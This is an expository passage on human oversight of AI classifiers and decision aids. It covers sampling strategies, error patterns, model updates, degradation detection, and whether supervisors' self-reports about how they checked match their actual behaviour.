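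In both studies, people answered without seeing the machine's answer. A supervisor who does the same for a handful of yellow pictures keeps most of this independence from the machine and makes only a few slow judgments. But nobody gives a second answer for the pictures with green labels, so the classifier's confident errors go uncaught, as they do under the yellow-only rule.

The face study also tested giving priority to pairs on which the two models disagreed, which improved accuracy faster through most of the review. Disagreement can expose a confident error if the other model gets the item right. But it doesn't reveal every error, because classifiers share many mistakes. Of the two classifiers that Liu and colleagues compared, the second was also wrong on about half of the first one's errors. Where both chose the same wrong label, comparing their answers would not have alerted a supervisor.

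## Checking a sample and learning where the classifier fails

Spot-checking means checking only some of the labels. If the supervisor picks those labels at random, a spot check can turn up any kind of error, including one the classifier made with high confidence or one that two classifiers share. Spot-checking works much better for estimating how often the classifier is wrong than for correcting its errors.

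Suppose three of the 15 labels on a page are wrong, and a supervisor checks five labels at random and corrects any errors among them. Of the 3,003 ways to choose five labels from 15, 792 miss all three errors. The supervisor therefore finds at least one error 74% of the time, but on average corrects only one of the three.

| Errors among the five labels checked | Chance | Errors left on the page |
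|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 3 |
| 1 | 49% | 2 |
| 2 | 22% | 1 |
| 3 | 2% | 0 |

A supervisor who checks a random third of the labels will, on average, correct a third of the errors. The precision of the estimated error rate depends on how many labels the supervisor checks, and hardly at all on the size of the batch. Suppose 4% of a batch of 10,000 labels are wrong. A supervisor who checks 300 at random will find about 12 errors and can estimate the error rate at 4%, give or take about two percentage points. About 388 errors would remain. With a batch of a million, 300 checks would give just as good an estimate but leave nearly 40,000 errors.

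### When a sample contains no errors

A clean sample doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of its labels, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean sample leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The error rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 clean checks, and about 1% after 300. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples. For five clean checks it gives 60%, while the exact answer is 45%.

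This rule is useful to the company from the earlier example, which had 10,000 confident labels and paid 5 cents per check and $2 per missed error. If its supervisor catches every error they look at, checking all the labels saves money when more than 2.5% are wrong. If a random sample of 120 labels contained no errors, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.5%. Checking the sample would cost $6, compared with $500 for checking everything. If four of the 120 labels were wrong, the best estimate would be 3.3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the company would need a bigger sample to decide whether to check everything.

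All of this assumes the supervisor notices every error in the sample. A supervisor who notices only 70% of them has in effect done 84 checks instead of 120, so the error rate could still be about 3.6%.

The supervisor also has to choose the labels at random. Checking the top row of every page, or the pictures that are easiest to see, gives an estimate only for those pictures. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, the project that classified responses from conversational AI systems, deliberately oversampled labels with low stated confidence. That is a good way to find errors, but raw agreement in such a sample will probably be lower than across the whole batch.

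### Which exam answers to check

People asked to oversee an AI system may not think of sampling at first. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops, each with three people experienced in grading either programming or psychology. A language model had graded 82 answers, 41 for each of two exercises. Participants had a sample solution, the answers on paper and 20 minutes to check the grading, or a little under 15 seconds per answer.

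Most of them began by using own-answer comparison on everything, grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. All four groups concluded that this was inefficient and that they couldn't finish. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI, but said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

When the groups reflected on the task, they proposed checking a subset of the answers and had several ideas about which to include. The right-hand column of the table lists what follows from each way of choosing and does not come from the workshops.

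| Answers to check | Participants' reason | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Those with full points or none, and unusual answers | They expected the AI to do worse on these | Errors on ordinary answers with middling points |
| Those where too few points could make a student fail | An undeserved fail is unfair and does serious harm | Points that are wrong but don't affect who passes |
| The easiest or most enjoyable | To finish quickly and have some fun | Errors on difficult answers |

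Choosing by importance makes sense for correcting errors, because a check is more useful when a mistake would do more harm. Choosing by the AI's weaknesses also makes sense if the supervisor knows them. These participants were mostly guessing, since they had hardly any experience of grading with AI and only 20 minutes with this system. A supervisor could test their guess by checking, say, 60 answers with full points or none and 60 of the others. If both groups contained about the same number of errors, the supervisor would have no reason to favour the extreme scores.

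The subset people check also determines whether they raise or lower scores. One participant concentrated on answers with full points, where he or she could only take points away, and felt bad about doing this to students. Another looked for answers that deserved more points than the AI had given, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Neither participant could tell from their subset whether the AI was too generous or too strict overall.

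All four groups designed interfaces that sorted or grouped the answers. Two groups left out a button to accept or reject each answer so that nobody would feel obliged to judge every one. Faas and colleagues collected ideas for such interfaces but did not compare how many grading errors each approach caught. They had also told participants to think about different approaches, so the workshops are better evidence of what experienced graders can come up with than of what they would do unprompted.

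### When checking is optional

Unlike the workshop participants, the twelve people in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) had a second task competing for their attention. They worked with a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could open any of them to review three pieces of satellite data, read the system's confidence, and agree or disagree. They could also skip a classification and spend the time on the second task, choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

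The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and participants did not know which. A six-minute trial had about 24 classifications, of which about eight would be wrong with the worse system and four with the better one. Reviewing only a few of them would not reliably distinguish the two systems. If a participant reviewed ten at random, spotted every error and judged the system to be the better one when at most two were wrong, they would misjudge the worse system about 31% of the time and the better one about 21% of the time. The actual task was harder because the researchers told participants that the system had information they could not see. When the images contradicted the system, participants could not be certain which was right.

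Rindfuss and colleagues recorded the percentage of classifications that participants reviewed, ignored or passively accepted in each 45-second period. They used these percentages, along with heart, skin, eye and brain measurements, to predict how much participants said they trusted the system. They therefore treated reviewing as a possible sign of trust, but this sign is ambiguous because participants may skip a review when they are busy with the map. The study also offers little help in deciding which classifications to review.

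### Checking by error pattern

An error pattern is a kind of item that the classifier gets wrong more often than others, such as blurred photographs or animals it was not trained on. A supervisor who knows of an error pattern can check the items that fit it and leave most of the others unchecked.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 of 1,000 pictures, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 pictures that are blurred. Checking all the blurred pictures would find 40 errors, while checking 100 pictures at random would find about six. Unlike confidence-first checking, checking the blurred pictures can also find errors the classifier made with high confidence, because the supervisor picks those pictures whatever colour their borders are.

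The method saves time only if recognising the kind of item is quicker than checking its label. It works well for exam answers, which a supervisor can sort by exercise or by points before reading them, and for medical cases sorted by the patient's age. It saves little time on the squirrels in the fifteen-picture task, because a supervisor who has seen that the animal is a squirrel already knows that the label "cat" is wrong.

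### Known patterns and flagged errors

In their 2025 experiment, Harris and colleagues varied which animals had the wrong labels. Each page had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. For half the participants these were on cats and dogs, and for the other half they were on squirrels and other small mammals, which the classifier could not handle, according to the instructions.

The researchers expected people to find errors on other animals easier to understand and faster to correct, and so to correct more of them. They also expected these people to rate the classifier's performance and purpose more highly and to be more willing to rely on it. People did find the classifier's workings clearer and corrected its errors faster, but they corrected fewer of them, and the other three ratings did not differ significantly. The p-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a difference at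 least this large if the kind of error had no effect.

| Average | Errors on other animals | Errors on cats and dogs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per page, out of five | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.001 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.1 s | 9.6 s | 0.026 |
| Rating of how clear the classifier's workings were (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | 0.039 |
| Rating of how well it performed (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | 0.127 |
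| Rating of whether its makers' purpose was clear (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | 0.728 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | 0.729 |

The written answers were consistent with the difference in understanding. People who saw other animals could explain the classifier's errors by how it was trained, while those who saw only cats and dogs had to guess at the causes. One person in the cats-and-dogs group wrote, "I did not know its process".

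Harris and colleagues warn that the difference in corrections is small and could be spurious. This caution applies even more to the difference in understanding, which has a larger p-value. Even if the kind of error had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

The researchers suggest that the difference in corrections, if real, arose because people became complacent when the classifier flagged every unfamiliar animal, or because they gave up some accuracy for speed. The menu may also have contributed, because only people who saw other animals could spot an error and still choose the wrong replacement.

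The experiment can't show how useful it is to know an error pattern, because the yellow borders already marked every error. Knowing that the classifier failed on squirrels gave people no advantage, but it would have if some of the squirrels had had green borders.

Oversight quality also depends on leaving right labels unchanged. Participants earned an average bonus of $3.30 out of $5.00. The missing $1.70 is the penalty for about seven wrong labels, but participants failed to correct only about three errors over five pages. Unless something else reduced the bonus, they must also have changed about four right labels to wrong ones. Harris and colleagues do not analyse these changes separately, so we cannot tell which group made more of them or whether the people who checked everything were responsible.

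### Was it wasteful to check the green labels?

All the green labels in this experiment were correct, so in hindsight the participants who checked them didn't need to. Harris and colleagues interpret these checks as a lack of trust.

The participants had less evidence than the researchers. Each of the five pages had ten green labels, so a participant who checked them all would have seen 50 correct labels and no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and at that rate almost half of all pages would have at least one wrong green label. After the first page, the participant would have checked only ten green labels, and the error rate could still be as high as 26%. A participant who looked only at yellow pictures had no evidence from checking green ones. Nobody received feedback until after the last page.

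The error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, but it is probably much lower. If every error rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the expected rate after 50 checks that found no errors would be about 2%. At that rate, leaving ten green labels unchecked would cost about five cents a page. That isn't much, but participants had no better use for their time after correcting the yellow labels. At the made-up speeds used earlier, correcting five yellow labels takes 14 of the 18 seconds, leaving enough time to check five green ones.

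So it was reasonable to check the green labels last. Checking them would have been wasteful only if it had delayed the yellow corrections or led people to change correct labels. In a job with thousands of labels and other work waiting, finding no errors in 50 green labels would be a reason to check fewer of them, but not to stop checking them.

### How well people learn a pattern

Harris and colleagues told participants about one error pattern in advance. A supervisor who has to discover a pattern needs to see enough errors, notice what they have in common and ignore irrelevant features. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different error patterns affect people who work with AI. The clearest experiments use an artificial game.

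In the 2019 paper *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2025 work on sensitivity with the same main title), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked people to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI system called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a label therefore made money on average only if the chance of an error was below 20%.

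The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could never learn to classify the objects themselves. They could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles. On average, they got better at this with practice. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more features.

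One player at first learned only part of the pattern in Marvin's errors. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour, but the player began by distrusting small red ones and kept accepting wrong labels for small blue ones. The player later learned about the blue ones, made a mistake on a red one, and treated all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds. *Beyond Accuracy* calls a rule that is too narrow over-fitted, and one that is too broad, such as distrusting all small objects, over-generalised. A supervisor with an over-fitted rule will miss errors, while one with an over-generalised rule will make unnecessary checks.

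Real classifiers rarely fail on every item of one kind and no others, so the researchers also tried less reliable patterns:

| Marvin's error rate on items that fit the pattern | On other items | Did players learn? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | Yes, but many were slow to trust right labels |
| 85% | 15% | Barely; about half made the best choice throughout |

The last version was hard partly because an error on an ordinary item looks like evidence against the pattern. It also gave players less reason to learn, because accepting a label earned 1 cent on average when the chance of an error was 15%, compared with 4 cents when it was zero. The result may understate what people could learn if the stakes were higher.

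Other aspects of the game probably make people look better at learning than supervisors would be. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which would also have removed some who tried and failed. Players got feedback after every choice, whereas a supervisor in batch review may never find out that a label they left alone was wrong. The objects had a few obvious features, such as colour and shape. A real classifier may respond to details that a person can't see or wouldn't think of, and its errors will then look random even if they follow a strict rule.

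Glasgow's team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tested learning with a real image classifier. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) reports that in an earlier experiment by Bos and colleagues (2019), which involved some of the same researchers, people did not learn to predict a classifier's performance over several trials. People also tended to assume that the classifier saw pictures much as they did.

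The follow-up had 149 participants and a classifier that sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball". Most of the "not baseball" photographs showed other sports. Participants first classified each photograph themselves, then predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw that answer. They did this for three blocks of 20 photographs. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would score 14.

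During the last two blocks, one group also saw the four pictures that the classifier's network represented as most similar to the target. If a photograph of a cricket match appeared with baseball pictures, for instance, that would suggest the classifier might label it baseball. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
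| Saw only the target picture | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Saw similar pictures from block 2 onwards | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

On average, people who saw only the target never matched the simple rule. They had some idea that the classifier made mistakes, but their guesses about where it made them did more harm than good. The similar pictures helped people beat the rule, but only by 0.3 pictures. One participant who struggled wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Some of the better participants changed their theories, deciding for instance that the field and uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

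Glasgow and colleagues chose pictures with misleading neighbours, so 60 pictures may have been too few to learn from. The experiment still suggests that supervisors should be wary of patterns they infer from a few dozen cases.

The similar pictures also made participants less accurate at classifying pictures themselves. Participants who saw only the target classified about 98% of the pictures correctly, while the other group's accuracy fell from 98.9% to between 92% and 93.5% once the similar pictures appeared. For a supervisor, this loss outweighs the benefit, because someone who is right on 98% of pictures can catch nearly all the classifier's errors by looking at each picture and comparing answers. Predicting where the classifier will fail becomes useful only when there are too many items to look at, or when judging each one is slow.

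Developers can reduce how much supervisors have to learn for themselves by telling them about the classifier's known weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls these details of how an AI system performs on particular groups of items "behaviour descriptions". Developers first have to find the patterns through their own testing.

### When the pattern changes

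What someone has learned about where a classifier fails can go out of date when developers replace the classifier. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developers then install a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

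They tested this with the assembly-line game. Marvin labelled 80% of objects correctly in the first 75 rounds and, after an update, 85% in the next 75. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before. If it had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players scored higher than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labelled correctly. They scored lower than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again and lost 16 cents each time they accepted a wrong label.

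Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (items that both versions get right) / (items that the old version gets right).

Suppose the old classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 items, the new one on 850, and both on 720. The score is 720/800, or 90%, but 80 of the new classifier's 150 errors are on items that the old one got right. A supervisor who checks only where the old classifier failed would miss all 80.

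When the researchers trained classifiers on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, the average compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. These updates were drastic, increasing the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, so routine updates may do less damage. They also found that adding a penalty for new errors during training could raise compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

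Performance can also decline without an announced update. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed a 2026 experiment in which 60 people monitored decision aids that began at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was bigger and when they had monitored the aid for longer, up to 100 trials.

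Detection is slow partly because error counts vary by chance. Over 20 trials, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors on average, and one that is right 80% of the time makes four. Someone who flags any aid that makes four or more errors would wrongly flag the better aid about 13% of the time and miss the worse one about 41% of the time.

From about the middle of the monitoring period, the aid that started at 90% had to show a larger loss than the one that started at 75% before half the participants reported a failure. People with the 75% aid saw more errors from the start, so they may have been readier to report a failure whether or not anything had changed, rather than better at noticing a decline. Reports from people with the 90% aid rose more steeply as the loss grew, which suggests that they did respond to its size.

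A supervisor who checks only the items that fit a known pattern is worse off than these participants, because the supervisor sees no evidence about the other items. A small random sample of those other items can provide it. If 1% of them are normally wrong, 20 random checks will find at least one error about 18% of the time. If the rate rises to 10%, 20 checks will find at least one about 88% of the time. A single error is a reason to check more of them, and several in one sample strongly suggest that the old pattern no longer holds.

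## Whether people do what they report

Most of the evidence that supervisors use these strategies comes from asking them how they checked. If supervisors say they check the yellow pictures first, concluding that they do assumes that they knew what they were doing at the time, remember it when asked, and answer frankly. It also assumes that they checked in much the same way throughout, because a single answer has to cover every page.

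An honest answer about strategy can still mislead if the person changed strategy partway through. Suppose Ben looks at every picture on the first three of ten pages, then switches to yellow pictures only, and writes at the end that he checked the yellow ones. His answer is correct only for the last seven pages. Participants in the study by Meyers and colleagues answered the strategy question after ten pages (150 pictures), and those in the 2025 study by Harris and colleagues answered it after five pages (75 pictures). Neither study reports where participants looked, so readers cannot compare the answers with what participants did.

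### What people can report about their own thinking

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they responded as they did, people name a cause that seems plausible. Their answer is right when the real cause is both easy to notice and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

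Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, participants received painful electric shocks during a learning task, and the experimenter then asked them to repeat it, giving some a good reason, such as the importance of the research, and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, by Bem and McConnell (1970), participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered theirs accurately. A supervisor who has gradually come to rely on the borders might likewise report having relied on them all along.

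People can probably observe the order in which they look at pictures more easily than they can observe their attitudes and what causes them. A yellow border is also about as noticeable and plausible an influence as an experimenter could design, so on Nisbett and Wilson's account most people whose checking followed the borders would correctly say so. But people whose checking did not follow the borders might also say that it did, because following them is the obvious thing to do.

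To look into this, researchers could ask people who have only read the instructions how they would check a page. If their answers resembled those of real participants, the participants might have been guessing too. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson for relying on this kind of similarity, which it says confounds the test. An outsider's good guess and a participant's accurate memory can produce the same answer.

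Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never paid attention to. In their model, people can report what they are attending to and, for a short time, what they have just attended to. Short-term memory holds only about four familiar items, and new items soon replace old ones. Some items reach long-term memory, and people can recall them later, though less completely. People asked about something they never attended to have to infer an answer.

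Under the model, a supervisor could describe only some parts of a monitoring strategy. "Start with the yellow ones" is a deliberate decision that a person can put into words and probably has in mind at the start of each page. Recognising a cat is different because, according to Ericsson and Simon, direct recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate steps to report. A supervisor therefore can't be expected to know whether they recognised the animal before or after reading its label, and that order is the main difference between own-answer comparison and a simple check of the label.

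With practice, people also stop noticing some of the steps they take. In one experiment they describe, people learned pairs of items using a linking item from an earlier list. After ten extra rounds of practice, significantly fewer reported using such a link. Similarly, a supervisor may think about the borders on the first page but follow them without thinking by the tenth.

Ericsson and Simon are sceptical of interpretive probing, their term for asking a question once at the end of a session with many trials. A person asked "How did you do these tasks?" might know the general procedure and state it, but might also remember a few trials and generalise from them, redo a trial mentally and describe that, or rely on general knowledge of how one ought to do such a task. The answer alone does not show which of these the person did.

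Specific answers are better evidence than general ones because they are harder to give without remembering what happened. The participant who reported "burning through my bonus" before switching to the yellow pictures described a sequence of events that the researchers could check against the record of that person's bonus. An answer that mentions only scanning or double-checking could come from anyone who had read the instructions.

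Frankness is harder to judge. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* also argues that Nisbett and Wilson's own data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter wants. Supervisors get such cues too, because asking which strategies they used to monitor an algorithm assumes that they monitored it. A paid worker who barely looked has little reason to say so. Some people do admit to cutting corners, though, especially when they can give a reason. One programmer in the study described next reported making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

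### Feeling thorough and finding the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared what people felt, did and achieved while supervising a software agent that wrote code for them. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some had chosen to check less when little was at stake, but others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking properly. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

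The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks in Python, in two rounds of three. In every task the agent wrote one function, and the participant had to run a set of automatic tests before submitting the code. Each round included one correct function, one with a defect that made the tests fail, and one with a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants learned how their three solutions had done.

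Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by having them rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

A silent defect is roughly equivalent to a wrong label with a green border, since nothing on the screen marks it. In one task, the program added up members' charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

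| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

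Participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way and two more that they found by other means. They could truthfully have reported that they checked the code in 65 of the 71 tasks, but the defect survived in 37 of those 65. In 23 tasks, the extra checking consisted only of general steps, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not understand what it meant.

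Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Of the 43 missed defects for which participants rated their confidence, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, after participants had seen their earlier mistakes, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

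Thoroughness ratings were more useful, but only for comparing a person with themselves. People who generally rated themselves highly had not reliably spent more time on their tasks or run the code more often than people who gave themselves low ratings. But when people rated themselves above their own average, they had usually spent somewhat longer than normal for them. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Ten rated themselves higher on that defect, four rated themselves the same on both, and one rated themselves lower on it.

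Even this comparison may make the self-ratings look more accurate than they were. Participants rated themselves after each task, so those who had just found and repaired a fault had reason to feel thorough. Time on task is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, but some of the extra five minutes presumably went on the repair.

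The experiment also suggests that people may not check in the same way throughout. Participants made an extra check in about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and about 91% in the second, so their accounts of whether they checked would hardly have changed. Yet the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increases in making relevant checks and producing revealing evidence were not. One participant, told after the first round that a solution had failed, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

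Recent events may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the effect is not established and needs further research.

### From code to pictures

People who supervise a classifier very likely also check some items and miss the errors in them. The chocolate inspectors described earlier sometimes looked at or near a fault and still passed the mould. Someone's confidence that a page is now correct is also unlikely to be a good substitute for counting the errors left on it, and two supervisors may mean different things by a thoroughness rating of 4.

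Supervisors of a classifier may miss errors for quite different reasons than the programmers did. The programmers had to think of a test that would expose the defect, run it and interpret the result. A supervisor who looks at a clear picture of a cat with the label "dog" does all of this in one glance. With pictures like these, supervisors probably miss errors most often because they don't look, and a simple report of which pictures they checked would capture that. A photograph that is blurred or shows a rare bird is more like the code, because the supervisor can look at it and still not see what is wrong. Expertise then makes a difference, as it did for the programmers. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

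The 39% success rate should not carry over. It depends on which defects the researchers chose, and the programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of them across the different tasks. They also had minutes for each function, while a supervisor in the fifteen-picture task has about a second for each picture.

### Watching signallers and tracking eyes

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British rail signallers who supervise ARS, a system that sets routes for trains according to the timetable. As in batch review, the system acts unless the signaller steps in. In 24 sessions of 90 minutes, a researcher sat with 21 experienced signallers and recorded every five seconds whether they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, which the researchers called quiet time. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements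 about the system, including "I trust ARS".

Signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring on average, with a range of 16% to 73%. Quiet time ranged from 4% to 66%. To allow for differences between workstations, the researchers compared each signaller with others at the same workstation and sorted the signallers into high, medium and low groups for each activity.

Trust did not differ significantly between the six signallers who monitored most and the eight who monitored least on any of the 19 statements. Signallers who intervened least were significantly more favourable to the system than those who intervened most on seven statements, including the one about overall trust. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 19 statements. Signallers with a lot of quiet time gave significantly more favourable answers on two statements, which is weaker evidence.

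With groups of six and eight, only a large difference in trust was likely to show up, so the result does not establish that trust and monitoring are unrelated. It does give researchers a reason not to use a trust questionnaire instead of recording how much people monitor. A signaller might watch the screens out of distrust, habit or a sense of responsibility. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their observations document what happened, not why.

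By chance, the researcher observed three signallers twice. One signaller's two sessions looked almost identical. Another's differed, partly because one session included disruption on the line. The third's differed a great deal, mainly in how often he intervened, although he was at the same workstation and trains reportedly ran smoothly on both days. Even an experienced person doing a familiar job may supervise differently from one session to the next.

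Observers also have trouble judging from appearance whether someone is paying attention. They coded signallers who sat up as monitoring actively and those who sat back as monitoring passively. They could not measure how much attention signallers paid while sitting back, but signallers often intervened straight after a passive spell, so they were evidently paying some.

Eye tracking could show in more detail how people monitor a system. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from ten people who watched aircraft and other targets on a simulated surveillance display and accepted or rejected an automated system's alerts. The system was right about 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants knew which. They filled in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks, and a statistical model estimated their trust in between. The researchers counted trust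 as too high if the score out of 100 was more than 5% above the system's reliability, and too low if it was more than 5% below.

They then trained a program to infer these states from eye movements. It recognised 88% of the segments with too little trust but only 51% of those with too much, and it labelled most of the rest as well-calibrated trust. This limits its use for detecting people who rely on a machine too heavily.

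The labels are also questionable. A trust score of 70 does not necessarily correspond to a reliability of 70%, because the two are on different scales. Most of the trust scores came from the model rather than from participants. Wang and colleagues do not report testing the program on people whose data was not used to train it.

Some researchers interpret time spent moving the eyes between points as a sign that a person is checking the system, and long pauses on one point as a sign that they trust it. But a person may also stare at something to inspect it carefully. Eye measurements in the coding study were also inconsistent. Overall, participants paused less often on tasks where they fixed the silent defect (147 pauses per minute) than on tasks where they missed it (167), but the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another paused more often on the task where they fixed it. Heart and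 breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successful checking from unsuccessful checking either.

### What each record can reveal

These measures summarise how the eyes moved. For a page of pictures, it is more useful to know which pictures people looked at. The next table compares this record with two others that are easier to collect.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
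|---|---|---|
| Override log | Which labels the supervisor changed, in what order, and whether the changes were right | Whether they looked at the labels they left alone |
| Response times | How long they took to reach each override | What they did in the meantime |
| Gaze | Which pictures and labels they looked at, in what order and for how long | Whether they recognised what they saw, or noticed something at the edge of their vision |

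Ana looked at all 15 pictures on the first page and Ben looked at three, but they changed the same three labels, so their override logs have the same entries. This problem is particularly relevant to the 2025 experiment by Harris and colleagues, because every wrong label had a yellow border. A supervisor who looked at everything and made no mistakes would override only yellow labels, and so would one who never looked at a green picture. Overriding a correct green label would suggest that the supervisor had considered it, but a supervisor could leave one alone either because they agreed with it or because they never checked it.

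Response times are easiest to interpret when people see one item at a time. On a page of 15 pictures, a supervisor who takes six seconds between two overrides might have looked at five other pictures, struggled with the menu or hesitated over one animal. A supervisor who corrects yellow labels in quick succession and then stops might be inspecting the green ones or waiting for the page to end.

Gaze can separate the last two, but it has limits. A supervisor can probably see the colour of a border without looking straight at it, so they may not have ignored a border just because they never looked at it directly. They may also look directly at a label without taking it in.

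### A test of the reports

With a few changes, the fifteen-picture task could be used to compare people's reports with their behaviour. An eye tracker would record which pictures each participant looked at, and the program would log each override and its time. Some pages would include a wrong label with a green border. After each page, participants would describe in their own words what they had just done, before seeing any list of possible strategies. Asking about one recent page follows Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask about specific events while people can still remember them.

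Different accounts would then lead to different predictions:

| What the participant reports | Where they should have looked | What should happen to green errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checking only yellow pictures | Few or no green pictures | Nearly all remain |
| Checking yellow pictures first | Yellow pictures, then green ones | Some or all corrected, depending on time |
| Checking every picture | Nearly all pictures, in an order unrelated to colour | Most corrected |
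| Checking a sample | Some pictures of both colours | Some corrected |
| Checking animals the classifier gets wrong | Mostly animals of that kind | Corrected if they fit the pattern |

The green errors would make the override log much more informative. If five of a participant's ten pages each contained one green error, someone who really looked only at yellow pictures would correct none of them, while someone who looked at every picture and had a 90% chance of catching each error would have about a 99% chance of correcting at least three. But the experimenters could not add many more green errors, because participants who kept finding them would have reason to start checking green pictures.

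Asking after every page might also change how people check. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may infer from a question what matters in a task, and may change their approach to have something to report next time. To measure this, the researchers could randomly assign half the participants to answer only once, after the last page. If the two groups looked at the pages differently, the repeated questions probably affected the checking. The researchers could also test how well the usual question works by comparing the final answers of the group asked once with their gaze records from all ten pages.

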